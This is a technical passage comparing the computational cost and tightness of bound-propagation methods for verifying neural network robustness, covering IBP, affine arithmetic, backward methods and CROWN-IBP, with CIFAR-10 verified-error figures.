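We can measure how much computation the sound methods need by counting multiplications for a fully connected layer. The layer has n inputs and n outputs, and is part of a network with d uncertain inputs where earlier ReLUs have added k error variables.

| Method | Multiplications for the layer | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2n² | 2n |
| Affine arithmetic | n²(d + k + 1) | n(d + k + 1) |
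| Doubletons | about n²(d + n), plus a change of coordinates of order n³ | about n(d + n) |

With n = 500 and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, IBP needs 500,000 multiplications and stores 1,000 numbers. Affine arithmetic needs 768 million multiplications and stores 1.5 million numbers even if k is zero. If 1,000 earlier neurons straddle zero, it needs about a billion multiplications. Convolutional layers near the input need less computation than this count suggests, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, so most of its coefficients are zero.

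Another family of methods works backwards from an expression for an output, substituting the previous layer's expression for each neuron until only inputs remain. At each ReLU, these methods replace the function with a linear upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. The substitutions multiply the weight matrices together, so these methods are also exact at affine layers.

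However, the lines depend on each hidden neuron's interval, and finding these intervals takes a separate backward pass from every layer. *Bound Propagation Approaches in Neural Network Verification*, an undated blog post, therefore rates the running time of backward methods as quadratic in the number of layers, and that of IBP and forward methods as linear. It describes backward bounds as generally the tightest but notes that nobody has proved a ranking. Its linear rating for affine arithmetic is too favourable when most neurons straddle zero, because k then grows with every layer.

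CROWN-IBP reduces computation by taking the hidden intervals from IBP and running one backward pass from the class scores. With nine score differences, the pass needs only about 9n² multiplications per layer for each set of expressions. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that CROWN-IBP's inventors mixed these bounds with IBP's early in training, when IBP's looseness makes training unstable.

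Bounds that take a lot of computation are hard to use throughout training. Gowal and colleagues could not scale one such method, by Wong and colleagues, beyond their medium network. On their small network, it was about 34 times slower than IBP, even with random projections to 50 dimensions to reduce computation. Tighter bounds also don't reliably produce better networks, since Mao and colleagues note that IBP training consistently outperforms training with more precise bounds.

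For a network already trained with IBP, the possible gain from tighter bounds depends on the radius. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP's verified error with that of a nearly exact solver on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, the solver lowered the verified error from 68.44% to 67.96% at radius 8/255 and from 55.88% to 49.98% at 2/255. Keeping the cancellation could therefore raise the share of certified images by at most about half a percentage point at the larger radius and about six points at the smaller one.
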